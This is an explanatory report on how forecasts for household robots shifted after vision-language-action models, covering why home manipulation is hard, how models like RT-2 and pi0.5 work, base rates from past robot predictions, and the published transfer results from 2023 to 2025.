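# How forecasts for household and dexterous robots moved after vision-language-action models, 2023 to 2026

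## What vision-language-action models are and which forecasts are at issue

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot movements. The term dates from July 2023, when *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) described a Google DeepMind network trained first on images and text from the web and then to control a robot arm. The company Physical Intelligence and many other groups have since built VLAs. Most of them intend their VLA to be a generalist robot policy, a single learned controller for many tasks, often on several types of robot.

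The models are relevant to a much older expectation that machines will one day do ordinary housework. People gave dates and probabilities for this both before and after 2023, on forecasting websites, in surveys of AI researchers and in public statements by roboticists.

### Why programmed robots failed in homes

Factory robots were lifting and welding with great precision while no robot could fetch a glass of water from an ordinary kitchen. Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007), in *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments*, attributed the difference to how much engineers control the robots' surroundings. In a factory, engineers can fix where each part lies, set the lighting and keep people away while the arm moves, so the program only has to handle a few known objects in known positions.

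Almost none of this holds in a home. A robot told to "put the cup in the sink" may find the cup on the table, upside down on the draining board or behind a cereal box. The cup may be a heavy mug or a thin glass, the sink may be full of pans, and somebody may move the cup while the arm is reaching for it. Kemp and colleagues listed thirteen such difficulties, including pets, stairs, clutter and furniture that differs from house to house. A programmer can write a rule for any one of them, but not for every combination. Toyota Research Institute's *Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation* (2019) made the same point about testing, that no laboratory can try out every object a robot will meet in somebody's home.

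Soft materials are harder for robots to handle than rigid objects. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but a towel takes a new shape every time someone drops it, and no short list of numbers captures that shape. In 2022, the review *Challenges and Outlook in Robotic Manipulation of Deformable Objects* still classed handling soft objects as an open research problem, considerably more complex than handling rigid ones.

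Contact with objects is another difficulty. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. It must also grip the glass hard enough to keep it from slipping, but not so hard that it breaks. Cameras show force only indirectly, and Kemp and colleagues judged many touch sensors of their day too insensitive for the job.

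They also note in their article that robots in 2007 could already take a drink out of a refrigerator or use a power drill, slowly and with great effort, if a human operated them remotely. The arms and motors were therefore only part of the obstacle. Another large part was seeing what was there and choosing the next movement, which a VLA is meant to do.

### From a sentence to a movement

A VLA works in a loop. At each step it receives the current images from one or more cameras, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), writes the model as a conditional probability $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is everything the model receives at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the next one or more movements.

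The pictures and the words go into a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about images. The network links words like "cup" and "sink" to particular regions of the picture, so no roboticist has to define a cup. Brohan and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format and asked the model what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The web data cannot supply the movement itself. They stated that RT-2's physical skills stayed within the range of skills in its robot data. The web knowledge let the model apply those skills to new objects and new commands.

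Next the model has to produce a movement, and designers have gone about this in two main ways.

RT-2 outputs movements as text. A language model writes in tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and Brohan and colleagues reserved 256 of them to stand for positions on a scale. Each command consists of eight numbers: three for how far the gripper moves (one per axis), three for how far it turns, one for how wide it opens and one that signals the end of the task. Every number except the end signal has a range divided into 256 equal bins. If the arm could move at most 10 cm to the left or right in one step, each bin would cover about 0.8 mm, and a value of 128 would mean almost no sideways movement.

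The alternative is a continuous action generator. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, the first VLA from Physical Intelligence, joined a smaller network, the "action expert", to the vision-language model. It outputs a chunk of 50 successive movements as ordinary decimal numbers, by a method with the name flow matching. In training, the researchers take a recorded chunk $A$, blend it with random noise $\epsilon$ in the proportion $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and train the network to estimate the direction that leads from the noise towards the recorded movement. In use, the network starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps:

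$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $v$ is the estimated direction and $o$ the current observation. After the tenth step the noise has turned into a movement the robot can carry out. The random start has a practical use. If a bottle stands in front of the cup, the arm can pass it on the left or on the right, and a controller that averaged the two would hit the bottle. Different noise leads to one path or the other.

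Speed is the other reason for the second design. The largest version of RT-2 ran on remote servers and produced one to three commands a second. $\pi_0$ can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second, which suits tasks such as folding. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes discrete tokens as often too slow and jerky for real-time control. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems, although better ways of compressing movements into tokens have kept the older approach competitive.

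The robot's control software converts the output into motor commands, the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again. If someone has moved the cup, the next pictures show its new position and the arm moves there. But most VLAs use only current observations, as Kadam and Parsa note, so a cup hidden behind a cupboard door is absent from the input. Some newer models add a memory.

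### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

Web pages do not record which motor commands lift a cup, so developers collect this data mainly by teleoperation. A person performs the task by controlling the robot remotely while a computer stores the pictures, the instruction and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given picture resembles what the operator did. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist who devised the test describes an operator performing a task hundreds of times to produce training data for one model.

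Robots that learned from teleoperated examples existed before 2023 and featured at the workshop that Kemp and colleagues reported on. The newer systems are larger in scale and build on a pretrained model. The robot data for RT-2 came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations across 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups, which would take a single operator roughly five years of full-time work.

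Developers usually follow this broad training with fine-tuning, which is further training on data from one task or setting. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$ took about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues want both stages because clean data alone do not teach the robot to recover from mistakes, and broad, messier data do not teach it to work efficiently. An operator who never drops a cup, for example, leaves no recording of how to pick up a dropped one, while the messier data include mistakes and corrections.

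Fine-tuning makes demonstrations harder to interpret. If a robot folds shirts well after fine-tuning on 100 hours of shirt folding, that may reveal little about how it would handle trousers, or the same shirts in another house. Transfer means maintaining performance on objects, homes or tasks outside the training data. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a test shows it, because most demonstrations feature robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings. Fine-tuning remains common. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), both top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, started from a released Physical Intelligence model.

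Collecting data by teleoperation is slow because every hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time. Developers have therefore begun to add video of people at work, simulation and the robots' own attempts, including failed ones. Kadam and Parsa cite one recent model trained on 20,000 hours of first-person video. How soon one expects a useful household robot depends a good deal on whether such sources can replace teleoperated data.

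### How a forecast becomes a number

Users of the website Metaculus answer questions such as "When will a robot first do X?" by spreading probability over a range of dates. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It shows the median date along with the dates at which the cumulative probability reaches 25 and 75 percent. Each question has written resolution criteria that define what counts as X. These matter a lot for household robots, because "loads a dishwasher" could require one success on video or fifty in unfamiliar kitchens without human help, and robots could easily reach those two milestones years apart.

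Manifold is a play-money market where users trade shares that pay one unit of a currency with no cash value if an event happens, so a price of 0.30 implies a 30 percent probability. A trader who believes the chance is 40 percent expects to gain by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. The person who creates a market also decides its outcome and may use personal judgement, so two markets with almost the same title can measure different things.

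Surveys of AI researchers commonly describe a milestone in a sentence or two and ask each respondent either for the years by which it has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, or for its probability by a few fixed dates. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers, combine the curves and report the year when the combined curve crosses 50 percent. Respondents answer once and cannot revise their answers when a new robot appears. A change between two surveys may be partly due to different people replying.

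Roboticists who make public forecasts often give a date without a probability. "Within ten years" might mean a 50 percent chance or near certainty, and "not before 2040" gives a lower limit but no best guess. These forecasts are still useful because they come from named people, often include reasons, and can be checked later. But converting one into a probability requires an assumption, which should be stated.

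A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, rather than the date on which the forecaster expects it. The event could happen well before or after the median. If the median is ten years away and the chance is the same every year, that chance, called the implied yearly rate, is $1 - 0.5^{1/10}$, or about 6.7 percent. This gives a 19 percent probability within three years. Real forecasts seldom have a constant yearly chance, but the calculation allows a rough comparison between a median date and a probability by a deadline.

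A falling price on a market with a fixed deadline may reflect only the passage of time. With the same 6.7 percent chance a year, the probability of success before a deadline eight years away is about 43 percent. Three years later, if there has been no success and the forecaster's view of the yearly chance hasn't changed, it is 29 percent. The same forecaster's median date would now be three years later. A forecast can also fall because the group of forecasters changes. In an example from Metaculus, the community prediction drops from 60 to 50 percent when one person withdraws, though the other two keep their numbers.

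### What would count as a proportionate change

Forecasts about household robots also differ in whether they depend on progress in task breadth or in deployment reliability. Task breadth is how many different tasks, objects and places a robot can handle at all. Deployment reliability is how often it finishes real work without human intervention, over long periods and in places its makers did not prepare. For example, a dishwasher does its one job reliably for years but has almost no breadth, while an eight-year-old will attempt nearly any kitchen chore but needs supervision.

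Some forecasting questions can be settled by one filmed success, and these depend mostly on breadth. Whether families will buy robots and keep using them also depends on reliability, so the same new model could reasonably move the first kind of forecast a lot and the second very little. These questions usually don't require a VLA, so a robot trained mainly in simulation or built on a video-generating model would also count.

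The questions are whether the forecasts moved after 2023, in which direction, and whether they moved as much as the evidence warranted. An impressive model does not automatically justify an earlier date, because forecasters who had been too optimistic could have learned from VLAs and still had good reason to move their dates later.

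## Earlier periods of robot optimism and the starting odds they suggest

A forecaster in early 2023 could compare about forty years of promises about household robots with what actually happened. This record matters because forecasters need a starting probability before they can decide how much to change it in response to a new model.

### Home robots of the 1980s

In April 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house* quoted a consultant, J. M. Cabet, who estimated that American homes had about 4,000 personal robots. He expected 4 to 5 million by 1990, or about 5 percent of households. The robots cost $1,700 to $4,500. The newspaper said they could do light cleaning and bring a hot drink, though one owner said his "doesn't really help much at this point".

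*Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018) gives sales for four of the best-known models: about 14,000 HERO-1s, 800 RB5Xs, 120 TOPO Is and 60 Geminis. That is roughly 15,000 robots, and few of them did housework. According to the Los Angeles Times' *At Home With Robots* (1988), HERO's maker sold its robots mostly to universities and training centres.

Androbot, a company of Atari founder Nolan Bushnell, made TOPO. TOPO had no arm or onboard computer, and its owner steered it by radio from an Apple II. Androbot projected $25 million in sales in 1984 and folded before its more capable model reached the market. The Gemini was a much better machine that kept a map of the house, plugged itself in to recharge and obeyed spoken commands, but it also had no arm. Its maker, Arctec, needed to sell 300 in the first year at $8,995 each to break even, and closed in late 1986. Michael Fowler, one of the Gemini's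 engineers, told Ohno that people scoffed at the list of features because they wanted a robot that washed dishes and clothes.

In 1988 Joseph Engelberger, who had produced the first industrial robots, told the Los Angeles Times that his company would have a two-armed household servant by 1991, for about $50,000. He said it would cook, clean, mow the lawn and repair the refrigerator, and that by 1997 it would cost about as much as a Volkswagen. At the time he could show only HelpMate, a 350-pound box that carried meal trays around a hospital in Connecticut. The servant never went on sale. Engelberger knew more about selling robots than almost anyone, so a forecaster could not have avoided this mistake by listening only to people with a track record.

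### Bill Gates and a robot in every home

Gates (2007) gave no date of his own in *A Robot in Every Home*, although people often remember the article as a failed prediction. He compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s and wrote that nobody could be certain when, or even if, it would take off. The dates he cited came from others. South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected the personal robot industry to grow from $5 billion a year to more than $50 billion by 2025, which was still two years away in early 2023.

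Gates thought that cheap sensors and computing, along with shared programming tools, would remove the main obstacles. An illustration in the article shows a laundry-folding robot connected to a home PC. He also expected most household robots to be specialised devices that looked nothing like people, which was already true of the robot vacuum cleaners on sale.

### Towel folding from 2010 to 2022

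Three years later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot that could fold towels. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2010) reported that a two-armed PR2, made by Willow Garage, folded single towels it had never encountered in 50 out of 50 trials, and also folded a pile of five. The robot lifted a towel, turned it in front of two cameras until the program had located two adjacent corners, and then folded it on a table. The university's announcement, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010), called this an important step towards a robot that makes beds or does laundry, but did not say when such a robot would arrive.

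A perfect score in 50 trials could not rule out a failure rate of 6 percent, or about one towel in 17. A robot that fails that often would still fold all 50 towels in about one of every 22 sets of 50 trials.

The robot was also slow, and NPR's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015) put its original time at 20 minutes per towel. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), the group's leader, Pieter Abbeel, explained why. Matching the pixels of two images took two or three seconds, and the program needed many viewpoints, so finding one corner could take five minutes. It then had to repeat the search for the second corner. The group eventually cut the time to a minute and a half per towel. But a program that looked for the corners of a rectangle was of little use with a sock, and NPR reported that the robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an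 inside-out onesie.

*SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) shows how far robotic folding had come just before VLAs. The researchers trained a two-armed robot on 4,300 actions with a single T-shirt. Starting from a crumpled heap, the robot folded that shirt in under two minutes on average and succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93 percent). With an unfamiliar T-shirt, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. It could not detect when a towel was smooth enough to fold until the researchers added 20 pictures of smooth towels to its training data.

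Avigal and colleagues reported that their system made 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with 3 to 6 for earlier systems. This probably overstates the gain, because Berkeley's later time of a minute and a half per towel already works out to 40 an hour, although towels are easier to fold than shirts. Avigal and colleagues also excluded trials that ended early because of a motion-planning error, and their robot worked on a clear table under an overhead camera. After twelve years of work, robots could fold faster and handle shirts, but only in the laboratory. Commercial towel folding did not begin until 2025.

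### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for disaster-response robots. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015) reports that 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks, with robots on battery power and a poor radio link to their operators. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three teams finished all eight, according to The Robot Report. The winner, the South Korean team KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Scientific American. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said a person could do the tasks in five minutes.

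Human operators did much of the robots' work. In *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Ackerman and Guizzo describe watching operators study the camera images and tell robots exactly where to put each foot. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' accounts and found that each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error. Small changes also caused failures. KAIST's robot had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than in practice. Atkeson's team used an Atlas, a humanoid that cost well over $1 million, and some part of it failed every few hours or, at best, every few days.

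Ackerman and Guizzo wrote that robots would not be ready for real disasters "for quite a while", but later in the same article they wrote that real disaster robots might come "in five or ten years". In early 2023 humanoid disaster robots were still not in regular use, but ten years had not yet passed, so the forecast could fairly be called late but not wrong.

### Three projects that closed

The roboticist Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008. In 2012 the company introduced Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that a worker could train by moving its arms. It hoped to bring robots to small manufacturers that couldn't afford a programmer, but sales were disappointing and the company closed in 2018.

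In 2019 OpenAI researchers, who were not developing a product, showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation moved the fingers. The hand succeeded about 60 percent of the time with easier scrambles and 20 percent with the hardest. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded the team, and one of the company's founders gave the shortage of training data as a reason.

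Everyday Robots, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, came closest to the household robot people now hope for. Its team was trying to build a general-purpose helper that learned its tasks, and had more than 100 prototypes wiping tables and sorting rubbish in Google's offices. Alphabet closed the project in early 2023, before the project had sold any robots. The work continued as research, and the 13 robots that supplied RT-2's data came from Everyday Robots.

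### Robots that did arrive

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot that arrived much later than its makers predicted. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. According to Gates, the best vehicle in DARPA's 2004 desert race covered 7.4 of 142 miles. Five vehicles finished the following year's race. In 2012, Brooks rode in one of Google's self-driving cars on a California highway. In 2020, Google's sister company Waymo opened its driverless service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public.

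Even that date is open to dispute. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to call the Chandler service driverless because remote staff still watched over the cars. He had also kept a list of 21 predictions about driverless cars as of March 2017. By January 2021, twelve had missed their dates and none of the other nine had come true. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020, but there were none.

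Robot vacuum cleaners took nearly twenty years to go from demonstration to product. Creative Computing (1983) described an RB5X robot cleaning a carpet in front of a small crowd, and the Roomba went on sale in 2002. Its maker, iRobot, has since put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, according to Brooks, who co-founded the company. Warehouse picking developed faster. Amazon held its first public contest for robots that pick goods off shelves in 2015, and by early 2020 Covariant had an arm sorting electrical parts in a working German warehouse.

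The table below counts calendar years up to early 2023. Gates has no row because he demonstrated nothing himself.

| Case | First convincing demonstration | Routine paid use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 1983 | 2002 | 19 |
| Driverless taxis | 1987 (or 2005) | 2020, in one suburb | 33 (or 15) |
| Warehouse picking arms | 2015 | 2020 | 5 |
| Rethink's Baxter | 2012 | 2012, maker closed in 2018 | 0 |
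| Towel folding | 2010 | Not arrived | 13 so far |
| Disaster-response humanoids | 2015 | Not arrived | 8 so far |
| OpenAI's robot hand | 2019 | Never arrived, team disbanded | 4 |
| Everyday Robots' office helper | 2019 | Never arrived, project closed | 4 |
| Home robots for several chores | None | Never arrived | 39 since the 1984 boom |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. The 1983 date for the vacuum cleaner is based on a magazine anecdote. For cars, dating the first convincing demonstration to the 2005 desert race instead of 1987 cuts the lag by more than half.

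### From the table to starting odds

A forecaster in early 2023 might estimate the chance that, by the end of 2030, ordinary families can buy a robot that routinely does several kinds of chores in their homes without human help. That forecast covers eight years.

The simplest method is to count how many past cases arrived within eight years of a demonstration. Five cases have about eight years of record after a demonstration: vacuums, taxis, picking, towels and disaster robots. Only picking arrived in that time, which gives 1 in 5, or 20 percent. The count excludes Baxter because Rethink launched it as a product and it did not last.

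This method treats a technology that arrived after nine years the same as one that never arrived. A yearly rate uses more of the information:

$$h = \frac{k + 0.5}{T}, \qquad P = 1-(1-h)^8$$

Here $k$ is the number of cases that arrived, $T$ is the total number of years that all the cases spent waiting, and $P$ is the probability of arrival within eight years. The extra 0.5 is a common correction that stops a list with no arrivals from giving a probability of exactly zero. For the seven cases with a demonstration, again without Baxter, $k$ is 3 and $T$ is 19 + 33 + 5 + 13 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 86. The rate is then 4.1 percent a year, and the probability by the end of 2030 is 28 percent. Other selections give very different answers:

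| Cases counted | Arrivals | Years of waiting | Probability by end of 2030 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three that arrived | 3 | 57 | 40% | 1 to 1.5 |
| All seven, cars from 2005 | 3 | 68 | 34% | 1 to 1.9 |
| All seven, cars from 1987 | 3 | 86 | 28% | 1 to 2.5 |
| Only the four that had not arrived | 0 | 29 | 13% | 1 to 6.7 |
| Those four and the home robots since 1984 | 0 | 68 | 6% | 1 to 16 |

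Counting Baxter as an arrival would raise the 28 percent to 35.

All these figures are probably too high for a robot that does several chores. They are counted from early 2023, when nobody had yet given a convincing demonstration of such a robot. If the demonstration came three years later, only five years would remain and the 28 percent would fall to 19. The formula also uses the same chance for the first year after a demonstration as for the tenth, but only Baxter arrived in less than five years.

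Which past cases to use depends on the robot. The three successes each repeat one job in a setting that limits surprises, such as a floor, a bin of goods, or a suburb with wide roads. They are a fair comparison for a machine that only folds laundry, and 20 to 30 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for one. A robot that does several chores has more in common with the cases that had not arrived. But a forecaster who excludes every success because it did something narrower comes close to choosing cases by their outcome. For the broader robot, about 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, seems a sensible compromise. A forecaster could defend 5 or 20 percent from the same record, but 50 percent would be hard to justify.

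### Whether the old cases are a fair guide

The argument for using these earlier periods to set starting odds is that, apart from Baxter, demonstrations came years before products. A plausible reason for the delay is that engineers choose the conditions for a demonstration, but a product has to work in conditions its customers choose. Atkeson and colleagues reported that behaviours that had worked perfectly in their laboratories became erratic at a DARPA test site with a supposedly identical set-up. Brooks blamed much of the delay in driverless cars on out-of-the-ordinary situations, many of them fairly common in city traffic, and homes have plenty of unusual situations too.

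Seven cases are few, however, and they are not independent. They share the same motors, the same generations of computer vision and sometimes the same people. One improvement in perception could have shortened several of the lags at once, so the true uncertainty is wider than the spread in the table.

Selective memory may also skew a list of past robots. Atkeson and colleagues complained that the best-known record of the 2015 contest was a pair of videos of robots falling over, one of which drew 1.4 million views in its first month. Someone who remembers the falls may forget that three teams finished the course. But people forget failures too. Hardly anyone remembers the Gemini, and a laboratory robot that never made the news won't be on anyone's list. Successful products are hard to overlook, so a list made from memory probably includes too many of them.

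The most serious objection is that engineers built the earlier systems one task at a time. Berkeley's corner-finding program did not help with socks, and SpeedFolding's training on a T-shirt did not fully carry over to a towel. If one pretrained model can learn many chores, each new chore should need less work, and the old lags would overestimate the time needed. This argument is good for perception and choice of movement, but weaker for problems such as a forearm that overheats or a robot that costs as much as a house. The OpenAI hand also relied on learning rather than hand-written movements, and its team still ran short of data.

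A forecaster can at least calculate how much the argument would change the odds. If pretraining halves the typical wait, the yearly rate doubles, and a starting probability of 10 percent by the end of 2030 rises to about 19 percent. The same assumption raises the probability for a single-chore robot from 28 percent to 49 percent.

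## What the models from RT-2 onwards could do

Whether the long past delays are still a good guide depends largely on transfer. From July 2023, developers published a series of results on transfer, almost always from tests they had designed and run themselves. Each group chose its own tasks and scoring rules, so a 62 percent in one paper can't be compared directly with a 94 percent in another. Comparisons within a paper are more useful because the same people tested two models on the same tasks.

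### RT-2 and web knowledge

Google DeepMind trained RT-2 on the same robot demonstrations as its predecessor, RT-1, a far smaller network that did not start from a vision-language model. The demonstrations covered seven skills, including picking up an object, standing it upright and opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues then ran about 6,000 trials of RT-2 and several older systems.

RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on instructions from the training data. Its two versions succeeded 91 and 93 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62 percent and RT-1 averaged 32. The hardest surroundings were an office desk with monitors and accessories on it, where RT-2 succeeded only about a third of the time.

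A second test used instructions that required knowledge absent from the robot data. One instruction was "move coke can to person with glasses", and another was to move a banana near the sum of two plus one. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 60 percent of these trials, the smaller version in 40 percent, and RT-1 in 17 percent.

RT-2 was also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, but size alone did not explain the gain. Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch, without the web pretraining, and its success rate in unfamiliar conditions averaged 9 percent. The same network with pretraining, and with web data mixed into its robot training, averaged 44 percent. A version eleven times larger, trained the same way, averaged 63 percent.

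These abilities all concerned recognising things. RT-2 still did badly at folding a towel or wiping with one, using tools, and grasping objects by the handle. In one trial it pushed a pen, which rolled off the table. Later VLAs can fold and wipe, mostly because their makers collected demonstrations of those tasks.

### Pooled data and open models

Three months after RT-2, the Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023), a group of 21 institutions, tried to get more out of existing robot data. In *Open X-Embodiment*, it pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot and retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on part of the collection to produce RT-1-X and RT-2-X. Arms from different makers have different joints, cameras and grippers, so it was not obvious that data from one would help another at all.

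Training on other robots' data helped laboratories that had little of their own. Across five such laboratories, the small RT-1-X model succeeded about one and a half times as often as the models they had built themselves, but it brought no improvement where a laboratory already had plenty of data. Partner universities tested RT-1-X on their own robots, so this is one of the few releases where the main developer did not run every trial. On Google's own robot, in tests of skills that occurred only in another robot's data, RT-2-X succeeded in about 76 percent of trials, against 27 percent for RT-2. The whole study included about 3,600 trials on six robots.

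Google did not release the RT-2 or RT-2-X models. In June 2024, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released *OpenVLA*, a model with 7 billion parameters that anyone could download and fine-tune. They had trained it on 970,000 episodes from the pooled collection. In 230 trials of 29 tasks on two robots, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, although it was about one-seventh the size. RT-2-X remained better on instructions that depended on web knowledge, probably because its training mixture, unlike OpenVLA's, still included web data.

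In October 2024 Physical Intelligence published $\pi_0$ and reported that it did much better at tabletop chores, such as clearing dishes and bagging groceries, than OpenVLA retrained on the same data. The company ran ten trials per task and gave points for partly finished work. The advance in $\pi_0$ was dexterity. After fine-tuning, it could take laundry out of a dryer, carry it to a table and fold it, which was well beyond anything RT-2 had attempted. But Physical Intelligence later acknowledged in *π0.5* (2025) that $\pi_0$ and other recent VLAs had been tested in environments that closely matched their training. By the end of 2024 a forecaster had seen robots recognise new objects and do difficult chores, but hardly ever do difficult chores in a new place.

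### Helix and Gemini Robotics

Two releases in early 2025 widened the range of robots that these models could control. One was Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure presented in February. It was trained on about 500 hours of teleoperated data and controlled a humanoid's whole upper body, including the fingers. In the best-known video, two robots running the same network put away groceries that neither had handled before. Figure said that its robots had picked up thousands of unfamiliar household items, but it published no table of success rates, so forecasters had to judge Helix mainly from video.

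Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics followed in March, with a full technical report. The team built it on Gemini 2.0 and trained it on thousands of hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots. They tested it with changes to the scene, the wording of the instruction and the movement required, and reported an average score more than double that of the best earlier VLAs in the comparison. Changes to the movement matter most for household work, since a mug in an odd position may require a different movement as well as better vision. After fine-tuning on at most 100 demonstrations per task, the model also succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of eight new short tasks. A hundred demonstrations of a short task take an hour or less to record.

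### Tests in unfamiliar homes

The release most directly relevant to household forecasts came on 22 April 2025. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) aimed to have a wheeled, two-armed robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never been in.

The training data included about 400 hours from such robots in roughly 100 homes. But in the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from fixed arms that staff could carry into many more homes, various robots in laboratories, and pictures and text from the web. The data also included recordings of people talking the robot through a job one step at a time, which taught the model to work in two stages. Given "clean the bedroom", it first writes out a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates one second of movement for that step.

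The trials took place in three real homes and, for most of the detailed comparisons, in mock kitchens and bedrooms. None of these places appeared in the main model's training data, but the four chores that Black and colleagues tested did. They ran ten trials of each chore for every model they compared, and a typical trial lasted two to five minutes.

The scoring gave credit for each step.

| Chore | Points available | An unfinished result | Its score |
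|---|---|---|---|
| Put four dishes in the sink | 8: one for each dish lifted, one for each dish placed | All four lifted, two placed | 75% |
| Put an item in a drawer | 4: lift it, open the drawer, put it in, close the drawer | Drawer left open | 75% |
| Put clothing in a laundry basket | 3: pick it up, get it into or onto the basket, get all of it inside | Sleeve hanging over the edge | 67% |
| Make a bed | 5: blanket over the sheets, each of two pillows, two more for neatness | Everything in place but untidy | 60% |

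An average of 75 percent on the drawer task could therefore come from a robot that finishes three times out of four and makes no progress on the fourth, or from one that earns partial credit every time but never closes the drawer. Partial credit is a sensible way to compare two research models over ten trials, because it extracts more information from each trial, but it is a poor estimate of how often the robot finishes the job. Black and colleagues also removed some trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes, so a breakdown did not necessarily lower the score.

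In the real homes, the robot made consistent progress on the tasks and scored about as well as in the mock rooms. Black and colleagues also trained six models, one each on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data each model saw the same. Average scores in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations.

They then trained a control model with data from the test rooms themselves. It scored about the same as the model trained on 104 other locations, which suggests that unfamiliar rooms were no longer a serious problem. Without the data from other robots and the web, even a model trained on the test rooms did significantly worse, so variety in the rest of the training mattered more than having seen the room.

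This is the strongest evidence of transfer in the series, because it compares the new-home score with a reasonable estimate of what the score would have been at home. However, each model had only about 40 trials. If both models had a true success rate of 70 percent and trials were scored pass or fail, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 20 points, so a moderate advantage for the control might have gone unnoticed. Partial credit narrows that range somewhat, and the upward trend across six models is harder to attribute to luck. The experiment shows that unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main reason for failure on these four chores, but the robot still failed for other reasons, so its score could equal the control's without being high.

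Black and colleagues list several problems. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Its arm could block the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. In its announcement, the company calls the model "far from perfect" and says it does not always succeed on the first try.

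In a separate test in two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot faced five items and had to move the one named in the instruction, which lay farther away than the others. A robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20 percent of the time. According to Physical Intelligence, the full model put the right item in the right place 83 percent of the time when it belonged to a familiar category, such as a cup or a pair of scissors, and 94 percent of the time when its category was absent from the robot's training data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the familiar items went into drawers and sinks, while the unfamiliar ones went only into drawers. When the researchers removed the web data from training, success with unfamiliar categories fell to 74 percent and success with familiar ones hardly changed, which is roughly what RT-2's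 results would have suggested.

The study's figure of 104 homes may be the useful one for forecasters, because one well-funded company could collect data from about that many. Before the study, it was reasonable to fear that a household robot would need data from many thousands of homes. However, the figure applies only to chores the robot had already practised elsewhere, and it was still unknown how many chores a company would have to demonstrate.

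### New robot bodies and new tasks

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025. The team trained a single model for a pair of small research arms, a pair of larger industrial-style arms and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. They showed that a skill demonstrated on one robot could run on another without new demonstrations, which the report's title calls "motion transfer". The model could also write out its reasoning before it moved. Rivière and Denain mention that it plugged power, USB and network cables into the front panel of a computer and removed them, and that it kept working when someone disturbed the robot.

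Transfer of this kind could save money, because humanoids are expensive to build and slow to teleoperate. If cheap tabletop arms can supply part of their training, a company needs fewer hours of humanoid data. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence went further with a study of transfer from videos of people. A month earlier it had released $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which used reinforcement learning on its own attempts to become faster and more reliable at tasks such as making espresso. On transfer, Rivière and Denain report that the related $\pi_{0.6}$ folded 50 items of laundry it had not seen before in a new home.

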